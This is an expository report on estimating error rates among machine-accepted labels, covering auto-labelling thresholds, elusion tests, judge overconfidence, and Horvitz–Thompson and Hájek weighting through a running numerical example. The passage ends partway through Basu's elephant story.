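# Stratified and confidence-weighted audits of automatically accepted labels

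## What an audit of automatically accepted labels measures

An audit of automatically accepted labels is an expert check of a random sample of labels that no person has reviewed, done to estimate how many labels in the whole set are wrong. A label is a short verdict on an item in a dataset, such as the political leaning of a news article, the subject of a photograph or whether a chatbot's reply was harmful. Expert time is expensive, so companies and researchers now get many labels from language models and other classifiers. The quality of those labels depends heavily on the task. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) cites accuracies from 48% to 94% for Microsoft Azure's labelling service.

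With a spread like that, few people want to automate everything, so they usually set a threshold. The judge is the automated system that accepts a label or sends it for review. It gives each item a confidence score, which is its estimate of how likely its verdict is to be right. Labels that score at or above the threshold are accepted without a human check, and a person confirms or corrects the rest. The judge can be the model that proposed the label or a second model that grades the first one's work.

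The project learns how often the machine's label was wrong only for escalated items, because a human reviews each of those and none of the accepted labels. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) assume that nobody learns whether a machine decision is an error unless an expert checks it. Their basic procedure audits every decision below the threshold and a small random fraction of those above it, because errors above the threshold would otherwise go undetected.

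Software that detects label errors is not a safe substitute for human review. Common methods train a model on the labels being checked, then flag those that differ from the model's predictions. This works if mistakes are rare. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of 400,000 labelled documents, found that mistakes were frequent and ran in a consistent direction, so the model learned them and predicted them with high confidence. The paper concludes that only human review could establish the error rate.

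### Threshold-based auto-labelling

The best-studied version of this arrangement is threshold-based auto-labelling. Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues (2022) analysed it in *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling*, with commercial systems such as Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth in mind. People label a small random batch from a pool of unlabelled items, a model trains on that batch, and the model then scores the rest of the pool.

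The algorithm sets the threshold using a separate set of human-labelled items, the validation set. For each candidate threshold, it computes the model's error rate on the validation items above it and adds a safety margin that grows with the uncertainty of that rate. It picks the lowest threshold at which the total stays within the user's chosen tolerance, say 5%. The model's labels above the threshold go straight into the finished dataset. Those items leave the pool, people label another batch from what remains, and the cycle repeats until the pool is empty.

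Even a system built to save human labels needs many of them for validation. Vishwakarma and colleagues set an error tolerance of 10% on Tiny-ImageNet, an image dataset with 200 categories. With 2,000 validation labels, the algorithm accepted nothing. With 10,000 and the safety margin on, it accepted 32% of the pool at an error rate of 9.0%. Without the margin, it accepted 44% at an error rate of 13.4%. Film reviews needed far fewer validation labels. With 200, the algorithm accepted 68% of the pool at an error rate of 2.3%, against a tolerance of 5%. Their theory puts the sufficient number of validation labels per round at roughly one over the square of the tolerable excess error, so halving that excess raises this number about fourfold.

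Testing thresholds on the validation set does not replace an audit of the accepted labels. In the Tiny-ImageNet run without a margin, every threshold had passed a 10% test on the validation data, but the accepted labels still missed the target by more than three points. This is probably partly because the algorithm tries many thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes, which favours thresholds that passed by luck. The experiments also set a separate threshold for each category, and the 10,000 validation labels provided only about 50 for each of the 200 categories.

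Later methods set the threshold more carefully. *HyPAC* (2026) keeps a language model's label only where its uncertainty falls below a cutoff, and chooses the cutoff from an upper bound on the error in human-labelled calibration data. Huang and colleagues go further and prove that their selection rule keeps the expected share of wrong labels among the accepted ones below a chosen level. In one test on hard mathematics problems with a 5% target, 4.7% of the labels their method accepted were wrong, compared with 11.3% for another method. Their guarantee covers the average over many hypothetical repetitions, so a single run can exceed the chosen level. The proof also requires the calibration items and the new items to come from the same source. A direct way to estimate the error rate in a finished batch is to check a fresh random sample of its accepted labels.

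### The share of labels an expert would reverse

Suppose the judge has accepted N labels. Let e = 1 for a label that an expert would reverse and e = 0 for one the expert would leave alone. An audit estimates the error rate R, which is the average of e over all N labels. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, instead define the accuracy of a fixed population of model outputs, which is 1 − R. The labels already exist and each is either right or wrong, so R is a fixed number, and the only randomness is in which labels the expert sees.

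This definition makes the standard assumption that the expert's verdict is correct. Vishwakarma and colleagues assume a "noiseless oracle", and Gibbs and colleagues list fallible auditors as an open problem. Real reviewers make mistakes, which can push the estimate up or down, but the examples below use a perfect expert to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

From here on, this report uses an invented example in which a judge has accepted 100,000 labels and the budget covers 1,000 expert checks. The labels fall into three groups by judge confidence. All of them cleared the threshold, so "low" means low among the accepted labels. The table gives the true error rates, which the auditors would not know.

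| Judge confidence | Accepted labels | Share wrong | Wrong labels | Checks expected in a simple random audit | Errors expected in those checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80,000 | 1% | 800 | 800 | 8 |
| Medium | 15,000 | 6% | 900 | 150 | 9 |
| Low | 5,000 | 20% | 1,000 | 50 | 10 |
| All | 100,000 | 2.7% | 2,700 | 1,000 | 27 |

The 2.7% error rate covers only the accepted labels. Suppose the same judge had also escalated 20,000 items, 5,400 of them with wrong labels that people then corrected. The finished dataset of 120,000 would have an error rate of 2.25%, but a third of the judge's errors (2,700 of 8,100) would remain in it. Gibbs and colleagues mainly control the fraction of machine errors that escape audit, which is a third in this example. All three figures are valid, but they are easily confused.

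Suppose an expert checks 1,000 of the accepted labels and reverses 27. From this result alone, the other 99,000 labels could all be right or all be wrong, so R could lie anywhere from 0.03% to 99.03%. Choi and colleagues derive bounds of this kind to separate what the checked labels prove from what the sampling method adds. Random sampling allows a narrower range because it makes a badly unrepresentative sample improbable and lets us calculate how improbable.

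One source of error in an estimate is bias, the gap between the true value and the average of the estimates that a sampling plan would give over all the samples it could draw. If the project used all 1,000 checks on low-confidence labels because mistakes are concentrated there, the expert would reverse about 200 of them. Taking that 20% as the error rate of the whole set would overstate the true rate by 17.3 points, and repeating the audit would give nearly the same result each time. Checking only high-confidence labels would give about 1%, which is too low.

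Variance is the other problem. It is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean, and its square root, the standard error, expresses the same scatter in percentage points. In a simple random audit every set of 1,000 labels has the same chance of selection. The estimate is then unbiased, and its standard error is

√(R(1 − R)/n) = √(0.027 × 0.973 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0051,

or 0.51 percentage points. Roughly 95% of such audits would give an estimate within two standard errors of the truth, so between about 1.7% and 3.7%. On a set of this size that is the difference between 1,700 wrong labels and 3,700. Halving the standard error would take 4,000 checks. (The formula ignores a small correction for sampling from a finite set, which would bring 0.513 down to 0.510.)

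The three confidence groups in the table are strata, meaning non-overlapping groups of labels defined before sampling. An auditor can draw a separate random sample from each stratum and choose its size. An item's inclusion probability is the chance, fixed before sampling, that the expert will check it. This is 1% for every item in the simple random audit and differs from item to item in other designs.

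*An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) used an audit with unequal probabilities of selection. An AI agent labeled 1,220 records, and auditors checked a random 293 of them, plus all 35 records that carried a low-confidence label. A record with such a label was therefore certain to be checked, while any other had a chance of about 24%. The auditors removed 31 of the 38 low-confidence labels, compared with roughly 4% of the agent's labels overall, so treating the two sets of checks as one random sample would overstate the agent's error rate. The analysis can correct for unequal probabilities as long as none of them is zero. If no high-confidence label can enter the sample, the error rate of that group can't be estimated without further assumptions.

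### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers used audits of this kind well before language models were used as judges. In American civil litigation, each side must hand over the documents that are responsive to the other side's requests, and the collections can run to millions of pages. Software scores the documents, and people read only those that seem likely to be responsive. In an elusion test, reviewers read a random sample of the remaining documents to estimate elusion, the proportion of them that are responsive. In the terms used above, the software has accepted the label "not responsive" for all the remaining documents, and elusion is the error rate of those labels. The survey *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* attributes the measure's appeal to how straightforward it is to estimate by sampling.

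The test became routine, and *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, the size that estimates elusion to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. That margin is the worst case, when half the pile is responsive. For an elusion rate near 1%, where a two-point margin would be of little use, the actual margin is about 0.4 points.

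Its weaknesses also apply to label audits. The first is that when a category is rare, a low error rate can hide a large share of missed items. In *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues give the example of a collection of a million documents, 100,000 of them responsive, in which the review discards 900,000. An elusion rate of 5% means that 45,000 of the discarded documents were responsive, so the review found only 55% of the responsive documents. Similarly, if 2.7% of the items in a dataset are harmful, a judge that accepts "harmless" for every item has an error rate of only 2.7% but misses all the harmful ones.

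A sample of the unread pile, called an elusion sample, also does not measure mistakes made elsewhere. In ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, the lawyer Douglas Forrest describes a hypothetical review that appears to have found 76% of the responsive documents when one samples only the unread pile, but 37% when one also samples the documents that people read and classified. Forrest also reports a real case from a 2026 working paper by the law firm Redgrave. An elusion sample implied that a review had found everything, while an expert's blind reading of a random sample from the full collection put the figure at 64%. Most of the gap came from documents that human reviewers had read and wrongly rejected, which an elusion sample does not include. Similarly, an audit of accepted labels does not measure errors among the escalated ones.

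Forrest advises plaintiffs, who gain from wider sampling. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia and four colleagues, also recommends a simple random sample of the entire reviewed population for most cases, although three of the five work for Relativity, a vendor whose elusion-based method Forrest criticises. Agreement between parties with opposed interests is better evidence than either recommendation alone. The paper recommends stratified samples only where there is a specific reason to think the subgroups differ.

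Rare errors are also hard to measure with a small audit. When a random sample contains no errors, a rule of thumb called the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the true error rate at about three divided by the sample size, so 300 clean checks support a claim of "under 1%". *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) used a language model to settle reference labels for data from clinical trial protocols. Human adjudicators checked 24 random items from outside the lowest-confidence group and agreed with the model on all of them. The paper presents this result, along with 35 confirmations among the 40 least confident items, as a sign of accuracy comparable to fully manual annotation. But 24 clean checks are compatible with an error rate as high as about 12%. In the running example, an expert who checked 24 random high-confidence labels would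 find no errors 79% of the time, even though the pile contains 800 wrong labels.

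## Labels that are wrong although the judge was confident

A confidently wrong label is an accepted label that is wrong even though the judge gave it high confidence. Most of the studies below use a cutoff of 0.9 for high confidence. In the running example, the 80,000 high-confidence labels have an error rate of 1%, the lowest of the three groups, but the group is so large that it contains 800 of the 2,700 wrong labels. The low-confidence group has an error rate of 20% and contains 1,000 wrong labels.

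The 800 errors among the high-confidence labels are 1% of those labels, 30% of all errors and 0.8% of all accepted labels. Published studies use all three denominators, so their figures are easy to misread. Someone who relies on a single confident label cares about the 1% error rate, while someone who wants to clean the dataset cares about the number of errors. If experts checked and corrected all 20,000 medium- and low-confidence labels, 30% of the errors would remain.

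### Calibration and unknown unknowns

A well-calibrated judge can still give wrong labels with high confidence. A judge is calibrated if, for example, 99% of the labels to which it gives confidence 0.99 are right. If the judge in the running example had given confidence 0.99 to all 80,000 labels in the top group, it would be perfectly calibrated on that group, even though 800 of the labels are wrong.

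The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|.

Because the gaps are absolute values, an underconfident judge also gets a high ECE, even if its confident labels contain almost no errors. The ECE also depends on which probability is used to compute it. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) computed the ECE of small language models in two common ways, first from the raw probability of the chosen answer and then from that probability divided by the total for all valid answers. Switching between them changed the ECE by 0.149 on average, and in one case from 0.891 to 0.066.

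*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) follows Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost in calling a classifier's low-confidence errors "known unknowns" and its high-confidence errors "unknown unknowns". In its example, a model trained on unrepresentative pictures confidently labels white dogs as cats. The term "unknown unknown" tends to suggest a blind spot like this, where one cause produces many errors, but a confidently wrong label can also be an isolated mistake.

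*Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) objects to defining these errors by a fixed confidence cutoff, typically 0.65 for two-way classification, because a cutoff ignores how often the confidence score implies errors should occur. It looks for places where errors are more frequent than that. By this standard, the 800 errors would be unremarkable if the judge had reported 99% confidence, but a serious finding if it had reported 99.9%. This is a sensible way to diagnose a model, but all 800 errors count towards an estimate of how many labels are wrong, whichever confidence the judge reported.

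### How often judges are wrong at high confidence

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 language models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers, each with one correct answer and one subtly wrong one. They measured confidence by asking the model for a number from 0 to 100, by repeating the question ten times and counting how often the winning answer came up, and, for some models, by reading the probabilities of the two options. Most models were overconfident. GPT-4o chose the correct answer in about half of the pairs, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was between 39 and 47 percentage points, depending on the method.

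The paper also gives accuracy for the pairs where the judge's stated confidence was within 10 points of either end of the scale. For a judge that picks the better of two answers, nearly all of these confidences should be above 90. GPT-4.1 was this confident on 38% of the pairs and wrong on 17% of those, which works out to 22 of its 129 errors. Llama-3.3-70B was this confident on 43% and wrong on 46% of those, or 70 of its 203 errors. The exact values call for some caution because Mistral-Nemo's accuracy was 20% on a task where random guessing would get 50%, so the scoring probably counted something besides wrong choices as errors. All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier.

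*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, October 2026) covers newer judges and more kinds of data. It tested five decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text, and the general-purpose model gpt-6-sol. The models judged whether each of 9,852 items from six annotated datasets contained a particular type of error, such as a false fact or a violated instruction. For four of the decision models, 10–30% of wrong judgments had a confidence of 0.9 or more. The share was 47% for the fifth, gpt-6-luna, and 69% for gpt-6-sol.

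Much of that spread comes from how often each model reports high confidence at all. The decision model clef, which had the lowest share of confident errors, gave confidence of 0.9 or more to only 25% of its verdicts, while gpt-6-sol gave it to 88%. Comparing each model's share of errors with its share of verdicts makes the two look much alike. In both cases, verdicts above the cutoff were wrong roughly a third as often as verdicts below it. For gpt-6-luna the figure was about half, and 23% of its confident verdicts were wrong. (These are rough calculations from averages over five error types.)

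Liu and colleagues define the overconfidence gap as mean confidence minus accuracy. Across the decision models, the dataset accounted for 58% of the variance in this gap and the model for 15%. The gap averaged 0.14 for violated instructions and 0.07 for claims that conflicted with a supplied source. Each error type came from a single dataset, so this difference may reflect the difficulty of the task, peculiarities of the data, or both.

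Karmakar and Chatterjee also found that overconfidence depended on the task. They tested five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which answered questions rather than judging answers. On MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with ten options per question, the models got 16–29% right and stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. On four easier benchmarks, their stated confidence was often about as well calibrated as their token probabilities, or better. Overconfidence measured on one task is therefore a poor predictor of overconfidence on another, so a project needs expert checks on its own data.

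The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison between judges. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared the decision model Jev with sixteen other judges, including GPT-6 Astra. On JudgeBench, Jev was wrong in 6.5% of its verdicts at confidence 0.9 or more, and GPT-6 in 2.0%. But these confident errors made up 12% of all Jev's errors (9 of 75) and 25% of GPT-6's (6 of 24). A better judge makes fewer errors in total, so its confident errors can be a larger share of them.

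*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) uses the third denominator, all cases. It tested chatbots on legal cases and reports the share of cases in which the answer was wrong and the stated confidence was at least 9 out of 10. This share was 6.7% for ChatGPT, 15.0% for Perplexity and 31.7% for Meta AI. Mean confidence ranged from 8.8 to 9.4, so a cutoff of 9 did little to single out unusually confident answers.

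Some apparent errors are mistakes in the reference labels. On HaluEval, a benchmark of correct and hallucinated answers, Jev disagreed with the supplied label in 171 of its 2,491 confident verdicts, and GPT-6 in 296 of 2,883. Li and colleagues took a subset of 240 answers and had a person re-examine the disputed ones without seeing the labels or the verdicts. Across all confidence levels, Jev's errors in this subset fell from 30 to 10 and GPT-6's from 32 to 4. The raw counts of confident errors on HaluEval are therefore probably much too high.

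A second language model is a weak check on the first. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Jev and three inexpensive language models make the same 5,003 judgments, drawn from seven benchmarks with human ratings. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the other models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the models' errors were independent. Some of this agreement may have arisen because the human raters followed conventions that the rubrics left out. Either way, checking whether the models agreed would not have exposed most of these errors.

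### Setting the threshold from sampled expert labels

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) gives a way to choose the acceptance threshold without assuming that the judge's confidence is accurate. The method, PAC labelling, limits the share of wrong labels in the whole finished dataset. The user picks a tolerance ε for that share, such as 5%, and an acceptable chance α that the share will exceed it.

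Each item has an uncertainty score, usually one minus the confidence. Let L(u) be the share of the whole dataset that is both wrong and has uncertainty of at most u. L(u) can only rise as u rises, because a more permissive threshold never removes an error. The method then works as follows:

1. Experts label a random sample drawn from all the items, confident ones included.
2. For each possible threshold u, the method uses the sample to compute an upper confidence bound on L(u), which falls below the true value with probability at most α.
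3. Starting from the most confident items, it raises the threshold until the bound first exceeds ε.
4. It accepts the model's labels below that point and sends everything else to experts, whose labels count as correct.

The chance of error stays at most α even when the method tries many thresholds. Let u* be the first threshold at which the true L(u) exceeds ε. The method can go wrong only by passing u*, which requires the bound at u* to fall below the true L(u*). This happens with probability at most α.

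The guarantee holds however bad the uncertainty scores are, but bad scores mean that experts have to label more items. Candès and colleagues describe a model that has low uncertainty on one group of items, where it is always wrong, and high uncertainty on another, where it is always right. Experts would then label the whole second group even though the model's labels were already correct. One remedy is to correct the scores separately for each group. For labels of political bias in news articles, grouping the articles by their outlet's leaning raised the share of labels that needed no expert from 13.7% to 16.7%.

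With ε and α both at 5%, the method spared experts 14% of the political-bias labels, 18% of the misinformation labels and 28% of the labels for a headline's stance on global warming. GPT-4o produced the automatic labels for all three tasks. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the image classifier ResNet-152 produced them and the saving was 60%. In 95% of 1,000 runs, the error in these finished datasets was at most 3.8% to 4.7%, depending on the task. Choosing between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each article raised the saving on political bias to 42%. *HyPAC* adds a second threshold and sends items of middling uncertainty to a slower reasoning model before any go to a person. On one set of mathematics problems, this cut the cost by 78.5% compared with using expert labels throughout, and the error stayed below 5%.

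A limit on the error rate of the whole dataset can allow a much higher error rate among the accepted labels. If a project accepts only 14% of the labels and experts supply the rest, a 5% limit on the whole dataset allows about 36% of the accepted labels to be wrong. The method of Huang and colleagues directly limits the expected error among accepted labels, which is closer to what an audit of those labels estimates.

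The same distinction applies to the baseline that Candès and colleagues used for comparison, which accepts every label with uncertainty below a fixed value. Dividing the share of the whole dataset that is labeled wrong by the share that is accepted gives the error rate among accepted labels, shown here for two cutoffs.

| Task and model | Accepted, uncertainty under 0.1 | Wrong, as share of whole dataset | Wrong among accepted | Wrong among accepted, uncertainty under 0.05 |
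|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global-warming stance, GPT-4o | 62.51% | 10.13% | 16.2% | 3.3% |
| Misinformation, GPT-4o | 50.44% | 7.07% | 14.0% | 3.8% |
| Political bias, GPT-4o | 17.76% | 2.95% | 16.6% | 13.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 60.28% | 3.15% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| ImageNet v2, ResNet-152 | 46.05% | 4.31% | 9.4% | 6.7% |

If GPT-4o's stated confidence had been accurate, fewer than 10% of the labels in the first three rows would have been wrong. The global-warming labels also show that confidence can abruptly stop being useful. Subtracting the results at one cutoff from those at the other shows that about 25% of the labels with uncertainty between 0.05 and 0.1 were wrong. That is the same as GPT-4o's error rate on the whole task, so labels with a stated confidence of 90–95% were no more likely to be right than the average label.

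GPT-4o came out in 2024 and ResNet-152 is older still, so the table is a poor guide to the error rates of current judges. But the arithmetic applies to any judge, and the recent results for GPT-6 and Jev show that errors at high confidence still occur.

### What confidence is still good for

A judge's confidence scores can imply the wrong error rates and still rank its labels usefully. The standard measure of this ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than random, and 1 means every correct verdict has higher confidence than every wrong one.

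Suppose the judge in the running example reported confidences of 99.9%, 99% and 97% for its three groups. If these were accurate, 80 + 150 + 150 = 380 labels would be wrong, but the actual number is 2,700. The confidences still rank the groups correctly by error rate, so an auditor can use them to divide the labels into strata and rely on expert checks to estimate the error rate in each.

Confidence can rank labels fairly well and still leave errors in the high-confidence group. In the running example, the AUROC is about 0.78, yet 30% of the errors are at high confidence. Real judges score both above and below that AUROC. Liu and colleagues report averages of 0.67 to 0.73 for their decision models. Li and colleagues report 0.75 to 0.88 for Jev and 0.83 to 0.91 for GPT-6 across three benchmarks.

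Correcting the reported rates is hard. Li and colleagues tried temperature scaling, which uses a single number to make all of a judge's confidences more or less extreme. The best correction made Jev's confidences more extreme on one benchmark and less extreme on the other two. On new items, it improved the probabilities for HaluEval but worsened them for JudgeBench and RewardBench, a collection of paired chatbot replies. For two-way verdicts, temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the labels by confidence, so an auditor who needs only that order can skip it.

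Sometimes a judge's confidence also fails to rank its labels by how likely they are to be right. When Li and colleagues had Jev look for hallucinations in 200 general replies without reference text, its mean confidence was 0.91, but it agreed with the human labels only 53.5% of the time. The AUROC was 0.498, so sorting those labels by confidence would have been no better than shuffling them.

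## Weighting audited items so that the estimate is unbiased

Suppose the 1,000 checks in the running example go to 589 high-confidence labels, 263 medium ones and 148 low ones. These counts follow Neyman allocation, a rule for getting the most precise estimate from a fixed number of checks. At the true error rates, the expert would find about 51 wrong labels, a raw rate of 5.1%, which is nearly double the true 2.7%. The raw rate is too high because low-confidence labels, which are wrong far more often than the others, make up 15% of the checks but only 5% of the set. Checking ten times as many labels in the same proportions would still give about 5.1%.

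Weighting each audited label by the number of labels it represents removes the bias. *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (Zhao, 2026) traces the idea to Hansen and Hurwitz, who suggested in 1943 that units less likely to be observed should count for more. *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952) gave the method its general form. Its abstract also discusses using a "supplementary variable" to choose the selection probabilities. In a label audit, that variable is the judge's confidence.

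### The Horvitz–Thompson estimator

Number the accepted labels from 1 to N. As before, eᵢ is 1 if label i is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let πᵢ be the label's inclusion probability, and let Sᵢ be 1 if the expert checks it and 0 otherwise. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the number of wrong labels is

T̂ = Σ Sᵢeᵢ/πᵢ,

and dividing it by N gives the estimated error rate. Only labels that the expert checked and found wrong add anything to the sum, and each adds its weight, 1/πᵢ.

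Rounding the expected findings to whole numbers gives 6, 16 and 30 errors in the three groups.

| Judge confidence | Accepted labels | Checked | Inclusion probability | Weight | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80,000 | 589 | 0.74% | 135.8 | 6 | 815 |
| Medium | 15,000 | 263 | 1.75% | 57.0 | 16 | 913 |
| Low | 5,000 | 148 | 2.96% | 33.8 | 30 | 1,014 |
| All | 100,000 | 1,000 | | | 52 | 2,741 |

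The estimate is 2,741 wrong labels, or 2.74%. The last column is off by one because of rounding. The estimate is this close to the truth because the counts used here are expected values, and a real audit's estimate would usually be further off.

Brewer (2014), in *Three controversies in the history of survey sampling*, pictures weighting as building an imaginary population from the sample. A unit that had a one-in-ten chance of selection stands for itself and nine others like it. Here each audited high-confidence label stands for itself and about 135 others.

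The proof that the estimate is unbiased takes one line. Each eᵢ is a fixed number, and only the Sᵢ are random. The average value of Sᵢ over all the samples the plan could draw is πᵢ. Therefore

E[T̂] = Σ E[Sᵢ]eᵢ/πᵢ = Σ πᵢeᵢ/πᵢ = Σ eᵢ,

which is the true number of wrong labels. The first step uses the fact that the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, which holds even when the draws depend on one another. The proof therefore covers an audit that takes exactly 589 labels from a group as well as one that decides on each label separately. If every label has the same inclusion probability n/N, the estimated rate is just the share of audited labels that are wrong, as the textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* points out for the general case of a sample mean.

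### What the proof requires

The proof does not require the judge to be accurate or the labels within a group to share one error rate. If the confidence scores were random numbers, the three groups would be arbitrary and the uneven split of checks would be wasteful, but the weighted estimate would still be right on average.

The estimator requires every inclusion probability to be known and above zero. Brewer gives this as the definition of probability sampling, and *Causal inference in network experiments* (2023) applies the non-zero condition to the same estimator in a different field. If πᵢ is zero, the term πᵢeᵢ/πᵢ is undefined, and the label can never contribute to the estimate, whether it is right or wrong.

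Suppose the project decides that high-confidence labels are safe and spends all 1,000 checks on the other 20,000. The estimate then centres on 900 + 1,000 = 1,900 errors, or 1.9%. Even if experts checked all 20,000 labels and found exactly 1,900 errors, the formula would still in effect treat the 80,000 unaudited labels as free of errors. The results would be consistent with any true error rate from 1.9% to 81.9%.

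You can detect this particular mistake by adding up the weights of all the checked labels, right and wrong. In a sound audit, the total is roughly N. Here it would be about 20,000 instead of 100,000.

A difference between the recorded probabilities and the real ones is harder to notice. If experts set aside some labels as too difficult to decide, a label enters the results only if the project draws it and the expert gives a verdict. *Worth Weighting?* (Miratrix, Sekhon and colleagues, 2017), a study of surveys with built-in experiments, handles this by multiplying the two probabilities. This works if the chance of a response is modelled correctly, but in an audit that chance may depend on whether the label is wrong. If experts skipped half of the wrong low-confidence labels and the analysis kept the original weights, the estimate would centre on 2,200 errors instead of 2,700. The safest course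 is to get a verdict on every label drawn, from a second expert if necessary.

### How much the estimate varies

The variance is easiest to work out when the project decides on each label independently, as it might if labels arrive one at a time. Statisticians call this Poisson sampling. Each Sᵢ then has variance πᵢ(1 − πᵢ), and Zhao's general formula reduces to

Var(T̂) = Σ eᵢ²(1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ.

Since eᵢ is 0 for every correct label, only wrong labels contribute, and each contributes its weight minus one. With the inclusion probabilities in the table, the sum is

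800 × 134.8 + 900 × 56.0 + 1,000 × 32.8 ≈ 191,000.

The square root of the variance is 437 errors, so the estimated error rate has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points. The high-confidence group contains 30% of the errors but accounts for 56% of the variance, because each error found there adds 136 to the estimated total.

The auditor doesn't know which labels are wrong, but can estimate the variance from the sample by applying the weights 1/πᵢ once more, which gives Σ Sᵢeᵢ(1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ². With 6, 16 and 30 errors found, the estimated standard error is 441. This estimate can mislead when errors are rare, because a group in which the expert finds no errors adds nothing to the estimated total or its estimated variance. An audit that misses errors by chance will therefore make the labels look accurate and the estimate look precise.

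Independent draws also make the number of checks random. It averages 1,000 here, with a standard deviation of about 31, so the project has to plan for perhaps 1,060. Drawing a fixed number from each group avoids this variation and slightly lowers the standard error, to 0.43 points.

### The Hájek ratio version

When the number of checks is random, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate can also fall outside the possible range. Suppose independent sampling selects 620 high-confidence labels instead of 589, and the 31 extra labels are all right. An excess at least this large would occur about one time in ten. The estimate of wrong labels is still 2,741, but the same formula estimates about 101,470 right labels, an accuracy of 101.5%.

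Miratrix and colleagues trace the problem to a failure to account for the sample's actual size. The usual correction, named after the Czech statistician Jaroslav Hájek, divides by the total weight of the audited labels instead of by N:

R̂ = Σ(Sᵢeᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ(Sᵢ/πᵢ).

In the unlucky sample, the weights add up to about 104,210, so the estimated error rate is 2.63% and the estimated accuracy is 97.37%, which now sum to 100%. *Randomized Graph Cluster Randomization* (2020) lists two general advantages of the ratio: the estimate always lies within the range of the units' values, and adding a constant to every value doesn't change the estimate's variance.

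Using the Hájek estimate instead of the Horvitz–Thompson estimate reduces the standard error much more for accuracy than for the error rate. Under independent sampling, the standard error for accuracy falls from 3.4 percentage points to 0.44, while for the error rate it falls only from 0.437 to 0.435. Zhao writes the Hájek estimate as the Horvitz–Thompson estimate minus a correction, which is the Hájek estimate multiplied by the proportion by which the total weight exceeds N. The difference arises because this correction is proportional to the estimate. When the estimated error rate is about 2.7%, even a 4% excess in total weight changes it by only about 0.1 points.

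The ratio estimate has a small bias, because the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages. For independent sampling, Miratrix and colleagues approximate this bias as minus the covariance between the values and the relative weights, divided by the expected sample size. In the running example, the bias is about 0.001 percentage points, or roughly one label in 100,000, which is trivial next to a standard error of more than 400 labels.

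*Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* (2021) describes the Horvitz–Thompson estimator as rarely a good choice in practice, because it is unstable in small samples. Zhao notes that the Hájek version usually, but not always, has the smaller variance. For an error rate, comparing the approximate variances shows that the Hájek version is less variable if the average weight of the wrong labels is more than half the average weight of all labels, where weight means 1/π minus one. In the running example, the average is 71 for wrong labels and 118 for all labels, so the Hájek version is slightly less variable. An audit that concentrated much harder on error-prone labels would give wrong labels lower weights, and the Horvitz–Thompson estimator could then be better.

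If the project draws a fixed number of items from each group, the weights always add up to N, so the two estimates are identical.

### Effective sample size

Unequal weights usually make a sample less informative than its size suggests. The survey statistician Leslie Kish proposed a summary of this loss, the effective sample size, which Healthcare Economist gives as

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²,

where w is the weight of each sampled item. If the weights are all equal, n_eff is n. For the 589, 263 and 148 checks it is 841, so by this measure the project has lost the value of 159 checks.

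The design is more precise than a simple random audit. With a fixed number of checks in each group, its standard error is 0.43 points, compared with 0.51 for the random audit, which would need about 1,440 checks to match it. Kish's formula therefore gets both the direction and the size of the effect on precision wrong.

Kish's measure of the proportional increase in variance is the squared coefficient of variation of the weights, here 19%. Little and Vartivarian point out in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?* that this measure assumes the observations have roughly constant variance. The audit violates that assumption by design. The variance of e is about 0.01 among high-confidence labels and 0.16 among low-confidence ones, which get the extra checks. According to *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples*, Kish acknowledged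 in 1992 that the measure can go wrong in some circumstances.

The figure of 841 is still useful for quantities that are only weakly related to judge confidence. If the project used the same 1,000 items to estimate the average length of its news articles, the uneven weights would probably reduce precision by about as much as losing 159 checks. For the error rate, the project should calculate the standard error directly.

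### Basu's elephants

Being right on average is a weak property if every individual estimate can be badly wrong. *An Essay on the Logical Foundations of Survey Sampling* (Basu, 1971) illustrates this with a story about a circus owner who wants to know the total weight of 50 elephants but is willing to weigh only one. Records from three years ago show that one of the elephants, Sambo, was of average weight, and the trainer thinks this is still true. The owner therefore plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50.

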